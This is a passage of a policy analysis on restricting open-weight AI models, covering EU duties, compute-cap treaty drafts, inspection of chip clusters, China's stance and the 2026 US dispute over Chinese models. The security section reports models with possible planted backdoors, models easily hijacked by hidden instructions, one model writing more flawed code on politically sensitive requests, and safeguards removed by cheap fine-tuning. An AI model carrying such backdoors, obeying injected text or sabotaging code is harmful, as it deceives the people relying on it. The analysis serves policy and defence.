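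Under the EU AI Act, the developer would have to notify the Commission, probably before training ended. It would lose the open-source exemption and have to write the technical documentation. It would also have to test what the model could do after hostile fine-tuning, reduce any systemic risks, and guard the weights until publication. If the tests showed no serious danger, it could publish the weights. If they showed a serious danger that its safeguards could not contain after the model was retrained, the developer should keep the weights private, and the Commission could ask it to do so.

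The ICFG rule would have forbidden publication regardless of test results, so the Commission would not have had to judge the evidence in time. Under the EU guidelines, someone who later fine-tuned the published model would become responsible only if they used more than about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the original training compute.

The same EU duties apply to a developer in China that offers its model on the European market. But if the developer of a model such as Kimi K3 ignored a request to restrict it, the Commission could do little to collect a fine unless the company had assets or business in Europe. Europeans could also still download the weights from a site outside Europe.

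## Proposals for an international ban, and China's position

A national ban on publishing weights cannot stop a laboratory in another country from publishing an equally capable model. How much this matters depends on how soon that happens, though opponents often treat it as a decisive objection.

### How long a national ban can delay a model

Take some level of ability, such as completing a particular simulated cyberattack. Let tᵢ be the month in which the best laboratory in country i could publish a model that reaches it. Let dᵢ be the delay that the country's law adds, which is infinite under a permanent ban. People everywhere can download such a model from month

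T = min(tᵢ + dᵢ),

the earliest date that any country allows. A ban in one country therefore delays public access by no more than the gap between the best model it stops and the best model published elsewhere.

If the United States alone had adopted ICFG's limit in 2024, open-weight models comparable to Llama 3.1 405B would have arrived five months later, with the release of DeepSeek-V3.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives rough figures for a halt in AI development. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next country would probably take a couple of years to catch up. If the American date is month 0, the Chinese date is month 6 and the next country's is month 24. By the same calculation as before, an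 American ban on publishing weights moves T from 0 to 6, and a joint ban moves it to 24.

Some researchers want a compulsory gap between closed and open releases instead of a permanent ban. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* opposes such gaps, partly because developers near a legal threshold would face uncertain liability. In the example, if only the United States required a 12-month gap, T would stay at 6 because the Chinese model would be released first. If both countries required it, T would be 12.

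These calculations assume that American companies would otherwise publish their best models immediately, but the leading ones already keep them closed. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, naming GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. When the first publisher is Chinese, an American ban does not change T. A Chinese ban would change T, but only until the best laboratory elsewhere published an equal model. If Kimi K3 is at least as capable as Muse Spark Open, which Meta published three months later, then forbidding Meta's release would not have kept that level of ability from anyone.

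The formula treats each country's date as fixed, but a ban in one country could change the dates for others. Foreign laboratories that build on published American weights would take longer without them, but they might also gain users and money if their American competitors disappeared.

A delay of a few months can still be useful because it applies to every new generation of models. At the rate of progress Lyptus Research measured, a constant five-month delay would roughly halve the length of the hacking tasks that public models could manage. It would also give software companies time to repair flaws, but it would help much less against an epidemic.

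If an equal Chinese model is already available, researchers and small firms lose little by not having an American one. Opponents who argue that a ban would change nothing therefore have a weaker case that it would deprive the world of essential tools. Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* avoids this problem by focusing on influence. Governments, universities and start-ups would build on Chinese models, and China would gain the commercial returns and more say over technical standards. The United States would lose out even if the public had equally good models to download.

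### Worldwide limits on training

The obvious answer to the objection is a rule that applies in every country. Several groups have drafted one, mostly to prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Their drafts limit the training of models and have a largely indirect effect on open release.

*A Narrow Path* (2024) is a plan to keep anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years. Countries would first pass their own laws, then set up international institutions to stop rivalry from undoing those laws, and finally develop the science needed to keep powerful AI under human control. ControlAI, the campaign group behind the plan, describes a licensing system in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a short brief for governments. Developers would need a licence to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, and data centres would need one to operate above 10^17 FLOP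 per second. Anyone building an application on a licensed model would also need a licence, which the regulator would grant automatically unless the application made the model significantly more capable.

The brief does not mention publishing weights, but much of its licensing system would not work after an open release. Applicants for a training licence must have procedures for shutting down a system that poses unacceptable risk, and the regulator could order a shutdown or delete a developer's systems. But neither the developer nor the regulator could shut down or delete copies on other people's computers. People who modified a downloaded model could also fail to apply for the application licence. A regulator that took these duties seriously would probably refuse to allow the release of a licensed model's weights, which would make 10^25 FLOP a limit on open release much like ICFG's.

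The data centre threshold suits the training threshold but would do little to restrict the use of published weights. It equals the rated speed of about 100 H100 chips. A centre just under the threshold, running at 40 percent of its rated speed, would need about eight years to reach 10^25 FLOP. But about 18 H100s have enough memory to hold Kimi K3's weights, so an unlicensed centre could run a model that it could not feasibly train.

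PauseAI (2024), another campaign group, wants all members of the United Nations to sign a treaty creating an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Training runs above a certain size, for example a billion weights, would need the agency's approval. Nobody could train a general model that had more than 10^12 weights, used more than 10^25 FLOP in training or was expected to exceed GPT-4's abilities, unless its safety could be guaranteed.

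PauseAI's proposal does not mention publishing weights either. Its closest rule is "Only allow deployment of models after no dangerous capabilities are present", which would cover open release only if publishing weights counts as deployment. Most of the proposal's effect on open models would come from its limits on training. Kimi K3 has nearly three times the permitted number of weights. DeepSeek-V3 is within both numerical limits but was more capable than GPT-4, so a regulator who foresaw this would have stopped it. Even the 6.9-billion-weight research models on which O'Brien and colleagues tested data filtering would have needed approval. PauseAI also wants developers to be liable for crimes committed with their models, which would deter open release more than hosted access.

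Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wrote the most detailed draft. It bans training above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval from American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It limits further training of older models, including those already published, to 10^23 FLOP.

No article in the MIRI draft forbids publishing weights. According to the notes, for existing open models "it is not feasible to prevent people from using them", so the draft limits how far people may improve them. But it would end the open release of new large models by ending their training. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used two and a half times the permitted compute, and Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 used even more. A developer could still publish a smaller model after inspectors had approved its training.

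These limits would do little against misuse of models that are already public. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token, so the largest training run allowed without approval, 10^22 FLOP, could process about 16 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues needed only 300 million tokens to teach dangerous biological knowledge to models that had never learned it, and removing ordinary safeguards takes far fewer. The draft would therefore stop someone from turning Kimi K3 into a much stronger general model, but not from training it to answer dangerous questions.

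An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), has the same ceiling but a much lower threshold for regulation. Developers of models above that threshold would have to follow safety rules, which might include information security requirements. If these required developers to keep weights secret, the treaty would prohibit publishing almost any modern language model.

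| Proposal | Oversight or licence from | Prohibition from |
|---|---|---|
| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | 10^21 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| PauseAI | About 1 billion weights (example) | 10^25 FLOP, 10^12 weights or abilities beyond GPT-4, unless safety is guaranteed |
| ControlAI | 10^25 FLOP | Certain dangerous abilities, at any level of compute |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training of older models |

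A milder treaty would make approval depend on tests. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, recommends auditing models above a compute threshold and letting national safety institutes pause the models' development. Developers could presumably still release the weights of a model that passed, if the auditors had considered what people might do with them.

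### Checking that countries comply

Training limits require governments to know what large numbers of chips are being used for. PauseAI lists ways to find out, such as tracking chips, monitoring electricity use, inspecting data centres and rewarding whistleblowers, but it sets no penalties for a government that breaks the treaty.

The MIRI draft would give each country 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. Inspectors would work there continuously. They could measure power use, rerun declared jobs to see whether the results matched, or limit the connections between chips to speeds fast enough to run a model but not to train one. They would also track new chips from the factory. Tracking them is feasible because TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and ASML is the only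 maker of the most advanced machines used to print them.

The threshold of 16 chips follows from the training limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24. Intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with 10,000 chips, but finding clusters of fewer than 100 would be much harder. The limit on further training is easier to evade than the main one, because 16 hidden chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks.

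Better algorithms would gradually undermine these controls, and a reader of *A Narrow Path* objected that monitoring large data centres would not prevent such advances. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. After four years at that rate, training a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP would take 10^24 / 3⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which 16 chips could finish in nine days. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research into more efficient training, and to forbid anyone to publish or teach it. PauseAI also suggests limiting the publication of such algorithms. In the United States, restrictions on publishing algorithms would face a stronger free speech objection than a ban on publishing weights.

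Under the draft, a country suspected of cheating would have to admit inspectors to the suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the treaty's Executive Council agreed unanimously. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own sites. To make up for this, Scher and colleagues rely on the two countries' intelligence agencies and on asylum for whistleblowers. Penalties would begin with measures such as sanctions and the surrender of chips. As a last resort, countries could sabotage or bomb a data centre to stop superintelligence from being developed there.

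Beijing would also have to control its own provinces. In the 2010s, some local officials under-reported air pollution to protect their factories until the central government sent inspectors. Officials in a city with a leading AI laboratory might be similarly tempted to hide a forbidden training run.

A treaty that restricted only the publication of weights would need far less inspection, because everyone can see a public release and foreign governments can download and test the files. But they would learn of a violation only once it was irreversible, and the offending government could plausibly blame a leak, since LLaMA's weights leaked. To prevent releases instead of punishing them, the treaty would have to let foreign or international testers examine models before release. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights, so there is at least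 some precedent for this with a Chinese model.

### What China has said and done

The Wire China, a news magazine about Chinese business, reports that China's government has encouraged open release while worrying about AI's progress. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Within a day, it overtook Claude Fable 5 to become the first Chinese model to top a well-known ranking for building web interfaces. On July 17, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but he also warned about the pace of AI's advance.

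The magazine judges that open-weight models have so far suited both Beijing and China's AI companies, but that limits may now be necessary. Open release has brought Chinese companies users around the world, including many who would hesitate to send their data to a service in China. But criminals can use a published model against Chinese hospitals and banks.

Chinese companies have begun to set their own limits. Z.ai gave security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights, and Moonshot filtered material on cyberattacks out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. DeepSeek's December 2026 scheme goes further because it could lead the company to keep a model's weights private. But DeepSeek decides for itself whether a model is safe enough to publish, as companies do under the Seoul commitments, and it has not yet had to apply the scheme to a difficult case.

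Moonshot's other restriction is commercial. According to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*, companies can use Kimi K3 internally for free but must make a deal with Moonshot to sell it as a service. This restriction does nothing to stop misuse, but it suggests that Chinese developers may publish less freely as their models become more expensive to train, whatever their government decides.

### Would China agree to a ban?

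The case for an agreement is strongest in biology. An engineered virus would spread to China no matter where its maker had downloaded the model, and the Chinese government would gain nothing from letting terrorists make one. A commenter on *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control*, an internet forum post, draws on a strategy paper which assumes that major powers can build or steal advanced AI anyway. Published weights mainly help weaker groups, and getting weapon instructions from a model takes very little computing power. A ban on publishing dangerous biology models could therefore greatly limit the groups that threaten both governments, and it would take little military power from either.

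In 2024 the two governments agreed on a narrow point about AI, jointly stating that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States start working with China now on standards for open-weight models and for testing whether models could help with weapons of mass destruction. This work would not require inspecting data centres, and DeepSeek's scheme already rates models for biological risk. But a shared interest does not guarantee a strong treaty. Countries have relied largely on non-binding measures to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975.

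President Trump hosted Xi at the White House on September 24, 2026, for a summit where AI safety was a prominent concern. Hedlin's article, published that day, explains why an American proposal on open-weight models might fail. If the United States had no open models strong enough for the rules to cover, China could see the proposal as a pretext for holding back its AI industry. The suspicion would be understandable, because a ban on publishing weights would deprive Chinese companies of their main way of reaching foreign users while American companies kept selling access to closed models.

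Hedlin wants the United States to build strong, safer open-weight models first, so that both countries would give up something comparable. Hedlin also wants it to share its safety methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. This might make a deal fairer, but if the negotiations failed, another country would be publishing powerful models, and T could come earlier. The plan makes sense only if the new models' safeguards survive retraining much better than those of current models.

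A training cap would reverse the imbalance. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI, which would make it easier for China to accept and harder for the United States. A treaty could combine the two approaches, with China restricting open release and the United States slowing the development of closed models. Each government would then give up its industry's main advantage, but each would have to trust the other not to cheat.

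Even if China and the United States agreed, other countries might not. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* argues that when a country restricts access to a technology, others invest in alternatives, as China did with chips and the United States with rare earth minerals. The US cutoff of Fable 5 has already given other governments more reason to do so. Training a leading model is difficult and expensive, so it might take them the couple of years that Scher and colleagues estimate, or longer. After that, a ban between China and the United States would last only if those countries joined it.

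## The 2026 US dispute over banning Chinese open-weight models

No international ban is close, and Chinese companies continue to publish weights that Americans download. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration considered limiting what Americans may do with published models, depending on where the developer is based. ICFG's proposal would instead forbid developers in any country from publishing a model's weights, depending on how much compute was used to train it.

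The two approaches would cover different sets of models. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with a third of the compute allowed by ICFG's limit of 10^25 FLOP, so the ICFG rule would permit its release, but a ban on Chinese models would prevent Americans from using it. If Meta's Muse Spark Open took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, the ICFG rule would prohibit its release, while a ban on Chinese models would not affect it. Kimi K3 is both Chinese and very large, so both rules would apply to it.

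### Senator Hawley's bill and the plans of 2025

Josh Hawley, one of the two senators who wrote to Meta about the LLaMA leak, proposed the first ban on January 29, 2025. DeepSeek had just released its R1 model, which sent American technology stocks plummeting, according to *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, from Senator Hawley's office. The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) would prohibit imports of AI "technology or intellectual property" developed or produced in China, starting 180 days after enactment. Anyone who wilfully broke the ban would face the criminal penalties for export violations, up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also ban exports of AI technology to China.

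The bill's definitions cover much more than open-weight models. It defines artificial intelligence to include any automated process that uses computation to "make or aid decisions", which describes most business software, and technology to include circuit boards and hard drives made for AI. However, it borrows a definition of "export" from existing law but does not define "importation", so a court would have to decide whether downloading a file counts. It also restricts importing models but not using them, so Americans could apparently download every Chinese model in the first 180 days and lawfully run the copies afterwards.

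Gupta and Reddie (2025) warned in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that the bill might weaken the American technical lead it was supposed to protect. The Senate sent the bill to the Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and Legilist's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action since. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

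Officials also considered less direct measures the same year. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on a trade blacklist and circulated draft supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models. The White House considered an executive order on companies that host such models, and security agencies considered issuing a warning. Colleagues who wanted light regulation blocked all these plans, but some of those colleagues had left the government by the following summer.

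### Kimi K3 and the threats of July

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, at first only as a hosted service. On July 20 Axios reported that the model's success had revived the earlier plans and that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. A White House official called such reports "baseless speculation" and denied that anyone had seriously discussed a blanket ban, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*.

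The denial covered only a blanket ban. The New York Times later reported that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had spent weeks debating intervention with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Five of the newspaper's sources described options including sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

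Officials justified action mainly by accusing Moonshot of theft. On July 22, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged that Moonshot had distilled K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5 and used American chips it had no right to have. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that he accepted ordinary distillation as part of open innovation but objected to large-scale, covert copying. Bessent threatened sanctions and blacklisting for companies that engaged in such copying.

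Moonshot denied distilling K3 from other models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* quotes Nathan Lambert's judgement that Fable 5 probably came out too late to matter. The dates support him, since the June shutdown meant Moonshot could have used Fable 5 for only about 18 days before K3 appeared. The broader accusation of distillation is more plausible, because earlier Claude models had been available for much longer. The Straits Times' *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reports that Anthropic had accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax earlier in the year of distilling those models on an industrial scale.

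Moonshot published K3's weights on July 27, despite American threats during the previous 11 days. It held the only copies during that time, and a rule like ICFG's could have stopped the release if China had adopted it.

### What each measure could stop

| Measure | Whom it binds | What it could stop | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade blacklist (the Entity List) | Suppliers of the listed developer | Sales of chips, software and technical data to that developer | Downloads of its models |
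| Sanctions | All Americans and American companies | Payments to the developer and contracts with it | Existing copies and perhaps free downloads |
| Liability for hosts | Companies that host Chinese models | Hosting by anyone who will not accept the liability | Models that companies run for themselves |
| Supply-chain rule | The American firms the rule names | Hosting, and sending data to services in China | Private copies, unless the rule covers use |
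| Bar on cloud business | American cloud companies | Agreements with Chinese developers | Models that anyone may host without an agreement |
| Procurement rules | Federal agencies and their contractors | Use in government work | Everyone else |

Putting a Chinese developer on the Entity List does not by itself stop Americans from using its open-weight models. American companies need a licence to send controlled goods or technology to a listed firm, but the list does not forbid them to receive files from it. Z.ai has been listed under its older name, Zhipu, since January 2025. Hugging Face still used its GLM-5.2 model in July 2026, and Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* notes that the programming tools Cursor and Windsurf had integrated its models. Listing may still deter cautious companies, which is probably why a source told Axios that it would effectively cut off American access.

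Sanctions go further because they forbid dealings in both directions. They would affect K3 most, because its licence requires any company that sells it as a service and has annual revenue above $20 million to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. If American law forbade that agreement, the large cloud companies could not lawfully host K3. A bar on cloud business would have the same effect. Neither measure would stop a cloud company from hosting a model whose licence requires no agreement.

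Sanctions are also legally vulnerable because the president would impose them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which does not let him block imports of "information or informational materials". Federal judges relied on that exception in 2020 when they stopped an attempt to ban the Chinese app TikTok. Users of Chinese models could argue that weights are informational materials, a question separate from whether they are speech under the First Amendment. The Commerce Department's supply-chain programme uses the same statute, so its rules might face the same challenge.

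A supply-chain rule could nevertheless restrict the most activity. The Commerce Department used its supply-chain powers in June 2024 to bar the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software, because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services. In January 2025 it banned a whole category of Chinese technology for internet-connected cars. A rule like the Kaspersky ban would name developers such as Moonshot, while one like the car ban would cover all Chinese models of a certain kind. But the Kaspersky ban did not make it illegal to keep using the software. It worked largely by cutting off updates, without which antivirus software soon becomes useless, whereas model weights keep working without any help from the developer.

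The proposed executive order would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Nobody can honestly guarantee that a large language model is secure, so a prudent company would stop hosting them. Microsoft already warns in its documentation that it has not evaluated models it does not sell directly, including open-weight Chinese ones, and leaves the assessment to customers.

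Procurement rules are the easiest to defend, since the government can choose what it buys. They can still affect much of the private economy, because a company that wants federal contracts may find it simpler to drop Chinese models everywhere than to maintain two systems.

### The letters and Amodei's reply

On July 22 a new group of start-ups, the Little Tech Association, wrote to President Trump, Lutnick and Kratsios to oppose a broad ban. The letter's 179 signatories, including the start-up investor Y Combinator, called a ban "a tax on intelligence" that foreign competitors would not face. They did not reject every restriction, and the association's director, Harry Godfrey, asked for "a scalpel rather than a sledgehammer".

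Larger companies followed two days later with a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Nvidia's version (2026) lists the original 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. Willison recorded 235 signatories by August 2 in *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and Microsoft's version of the letter (2026) reports more than 270 as of August 3.

The companies conceded that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use and that a few closed providers would become single points of failure. They also asked officials to distinguish between distillation as a technique and unlawful extraction from closed models. Their letter does not mention China, which let them defend open weights in general without vouching for Moonshot or Z.ai.

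OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but did so over the following weekend. Anthropic never signed, which led David Sacks, a former White House AI chief who still advised the administration, to accuse it of using safety to protect its business. On July 27 Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

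Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for conquest or repression. Restricting published models would not help, because the government could train a model in secret and give it only to its army. Amodei instead wants to limit China's supply of chips and stop industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers do more with the chips they have. He favours mandatory safety tests to guard against misuse by criminals and terrorists.

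*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* expresses suspicion that acting against distillation would indirectly ban Chinese models based on unproven allegations. Amodei's statement calls for measures to deter distillation but does not specify the penalty, which leaves this possibility open. If the government closed fraudulent accounts or prosecuted the people behind them, American users could keep the models. If it sanctioned the developers or barred companies from hosting their models, users would lose much the same access as under a ban.

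### The retreat and the House report

In August the administration backed down for the time being. It turned to making American models more competitive after the outcry from Silicon Valley, according to The Decoder's summary of the New York Times report. The White House's new framework for voluntary testing also left out open models, though Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) noted that officials were still negotiating over Chinese models separately.

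Narrower measures followed. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In October the government announced an order banning DeepSeek from federal civilian systems. In November the Commerce Department acted against Chinese developers' remote use of American chips, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

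The political argument resumed on November 20, when two Republican House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation. Their report, on the website of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), examines three American companies. Airbnb used Alibaba's models in customer support, and DoorDash had approved several families of Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, had built its own programming model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

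According to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, Garbarino and Moolenaar recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stopping federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. They did not recommend a general ban on private companies using the models. They also want a national programme to build American open-weight models, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models and other components inside a product. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, counts 12 recommendations in all.

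### The security case

Garbarino and Moolenaar compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The two expect AI models to be harder to remove, because companies modify them, rename them and build them into other products.

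The comparison with Huawei holds for the cost of switching but is weaker on control. Huawei could service and update its equipment, whereas a company that runs downloaded weights on its own servers sends nothing to China, and Moonshot cannot switch off its copy. The company still depends on Chinese developers for the next model. Garbarino and Moolenaar point out that new licences make some large users negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. They also argue that state investment and subsidised computing let Chinese developers charge prices that American developers struggle to match. A company could then lack a good American alternative when the terms change.

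Running a model locally also does not remove whatever its developer trained into it. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official, reports that CAISI found each new Chinese model it tested to be more closely aligned with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. The models were also unusually easy to hijack through instructions hidden in the text they read. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when the request mentioned subjects the party considers sensitive. This might be a side effect of training the model to avoid certain subjects rather than sabotage, but a customer would get the flawed code either way.

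A deliberate backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular phrase or situation, would be more serious, and testers would be unlikely to find one without knowing the trigger. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, considers this part of the House report vague because hidden risks might exist in any AI system, whatever its origin. They might, but the risk is greater if a government can order a developer to plant a backdoor and keep quiet about it. The Kaspersky ban rested on the same reasoning and did not require proof that the software had done anything wrong.

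Careful users can reduce these risks. DoorDash told the committees that it treats everything a model receives, produces or proposes to do as untrusted, accepts only secure file formats, and uses several overlapping safeguards. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, doubts that most companies will take such precautions when a cheap model is available. His doubt is a reason to restrict the models' use in power grids and hospitals, where a failure harms many people besides the customer, but a much weaker reason to stop a software start-up from using K3 to draft code that its engineers will check.

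Garbarino and Moolenaar also warn about cyberattacks, citing a series of break-ins at large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This is one of the few reported cases of serious harm involving an open-weight model, but it is poor evidence for restricting American companies, because such rules would not have bound the attacker. A rule that prevented the model's publication might have stopped the attacks if the attacker had found no substitute. ICFG's compute limit would probably have allowed the model's release, since it was DeepSeek's.

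### Enforcing a rule after publication

Opponents and supporters of restrictions agree that nobody can trace every copy of a downloaded model. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would apply to an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, a Chinese model improved by an American start-up, or a derivative hosted in Europe. An investigator with two sets of weights can often tell whether one came from the other. But a company offering a product over the internet does not have to show anyone its weights, and a model distilled from a Chinese one need not share any weights with it.

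Enforcement would therefore depend on the places where use is visible, and a model's size affects how many users go through them. Renting the 18 or so H100 chips needed to hold K3's weights costs about $32,000 a month at $2.50 an hour each, even when nobody is using the model. Most small companies will instead pay a host that shares the chips among many customers, so a rule for hosts would reach most of them. Such a rule would hardly affect a model that fits on one consumer graphics card, because its users don't need a host.

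An AI bill of materials would make more use visible, but it would rely on companies to tell the truth. Federal contractors have a strong reason to do so, since lying to the government about a product can lead to fraud charges, but a start-up with no government customers has less to fear. Garbarino and Moolenaar concede that use is already hard to measure. Uren reports that 60 percent of American requests on the routing service OpenRouter in August 2026, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Such figures exclude models that companies run privately.

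Restrictions can also work without an enforceable ban. A source familiar with the government's discussions described to Axios a "slower and more durable" approach that combined procurement rules and blacklist threats with public pressure on American companies. Anysphere told the House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", although no law required it to. Anysphere also had a commercial reason, because SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, had bought it in August.

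These tools work on companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect. Amodei has pointed out that people who misuse models are seldom legitimate American businesses, and this is therefore a strong objection to restrictions meant to prevent cyberattacks or bioweapons. A hosting ban might even make such misuse harder to detect, because people who move to private servers or foreign hosts escape the oversight of American hosts. But the objection does not apply to worries about backdoors, insecure code or dependence, since those risks affect law-abiding users.

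### Who would pay and who would gain

Suhail Doshi, founder of the start-up Particle and a member of the Little Tech Association, expected a ban to kill "hundreds of companies" instantly. The association's letter cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. This is evidence of wide use, but the survey covered founders in the signatories' network. The figure also includes American and European models, which a ban on Chinese models would not affect.

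The loss depends mainly on the price of the best permitted substitute. If a start-up spends a share s of its costs on Chinese models, and replacing them costs r times as much for the same work, its total costs rise by a factor of

1 − s + s × r.

Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through a hosted service. At that price, a company that spends a fifth of its budget on Chinese models would see its total costs rise to 6.8 times their current level (0.8 + 0.2 × 30), which few young companies would survive. If the substitute cost three times as much, total costs would rise by 40 percent. Thirty is the top of the range, so the harm to most companies would fall somewhere between minor and ruinous. A better American open model would reduce the loss. Meta released Muse Spark Open in October, after the start-ups had written their letter, but Garbarino and Moolenaar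 still found no American open model that matched the Chinese ones on both price and performance.

A ban would bring closed developers more customers, and Amodei acknowledged that it would protect American AI companies from competition. Critics allege regulatory capture, in which companies use rules meant to benefit the public to shut out their rivals. Sacks accused "the leading closed labs" of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. An anonymous source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies approached officials with an idea for banning open models. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, citing national security.

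OpenAI told the newspaper that both open and closed models have a role. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, a spokesperson said Chinese progress was a reason for a national framework to evaluate new models and "not an argument against openness". OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said he had not discussed a ban on Chinese open models with anyone in the administration. Anthropic declined to comment to the New York Times, but Amodei's denial had already appeared.

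These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Both companies openly warned officials about powerful open-weight models and asked for action against distillation. Someone who considers such action a disguised ban could honestly say the companies lobbied for one, even if their denials were also honest. The public reports include no document in which either company asks for a ban, and the most specific accusation comes from an unnamed source who spoke of "allies" as well as the laboratories.

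Opponents of a ban had money at stake too. Nvidia sells chips for running open models, Microsoft and Amazon charge for hosting the models, and Y Combinator invests in companies that use them. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money and market power. These interests are a reason to check each side's factual claims, but they do not show which side is right about the risks.

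The objection about competition is stronger against a rule like ICFG's than against a ban on Chinese models. That ban would leave Americans free to use open models from Meta, Nvidia and Mistral, which would share the customers that Moonshot and Z.ai lost. A compute limit would stop all these developers from publishing the weights of their largest models, so customers who wanted models that capable would have to buy access from a company that sets the price.

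## Bills that would require approval before release

Another option is to forbid a release only if the model fails a safety test, regardless of who made it or how much compute it took. Dario Amodei proposed such testing in July 2026 as an alternative to banning Chinese models. By December, members of Congress had put forward several bills that would let the government block a dangerous model, open or closed. The Trump administration had already set up a voluntary testing programme that excluded open-weight models.

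### The voluntary programme and its exemption

The programme began with *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order gave three agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability and to decide which results would make a model a "covered frontier model". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that an earlier version had allowed 90 days. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

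On August 4, officials told executives from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that open-weight models would be exempt. The White House did not publish the framework, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it defined a covered frontier model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining "state-of-the-art". According to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), officials said they might still extend the programme to open models.

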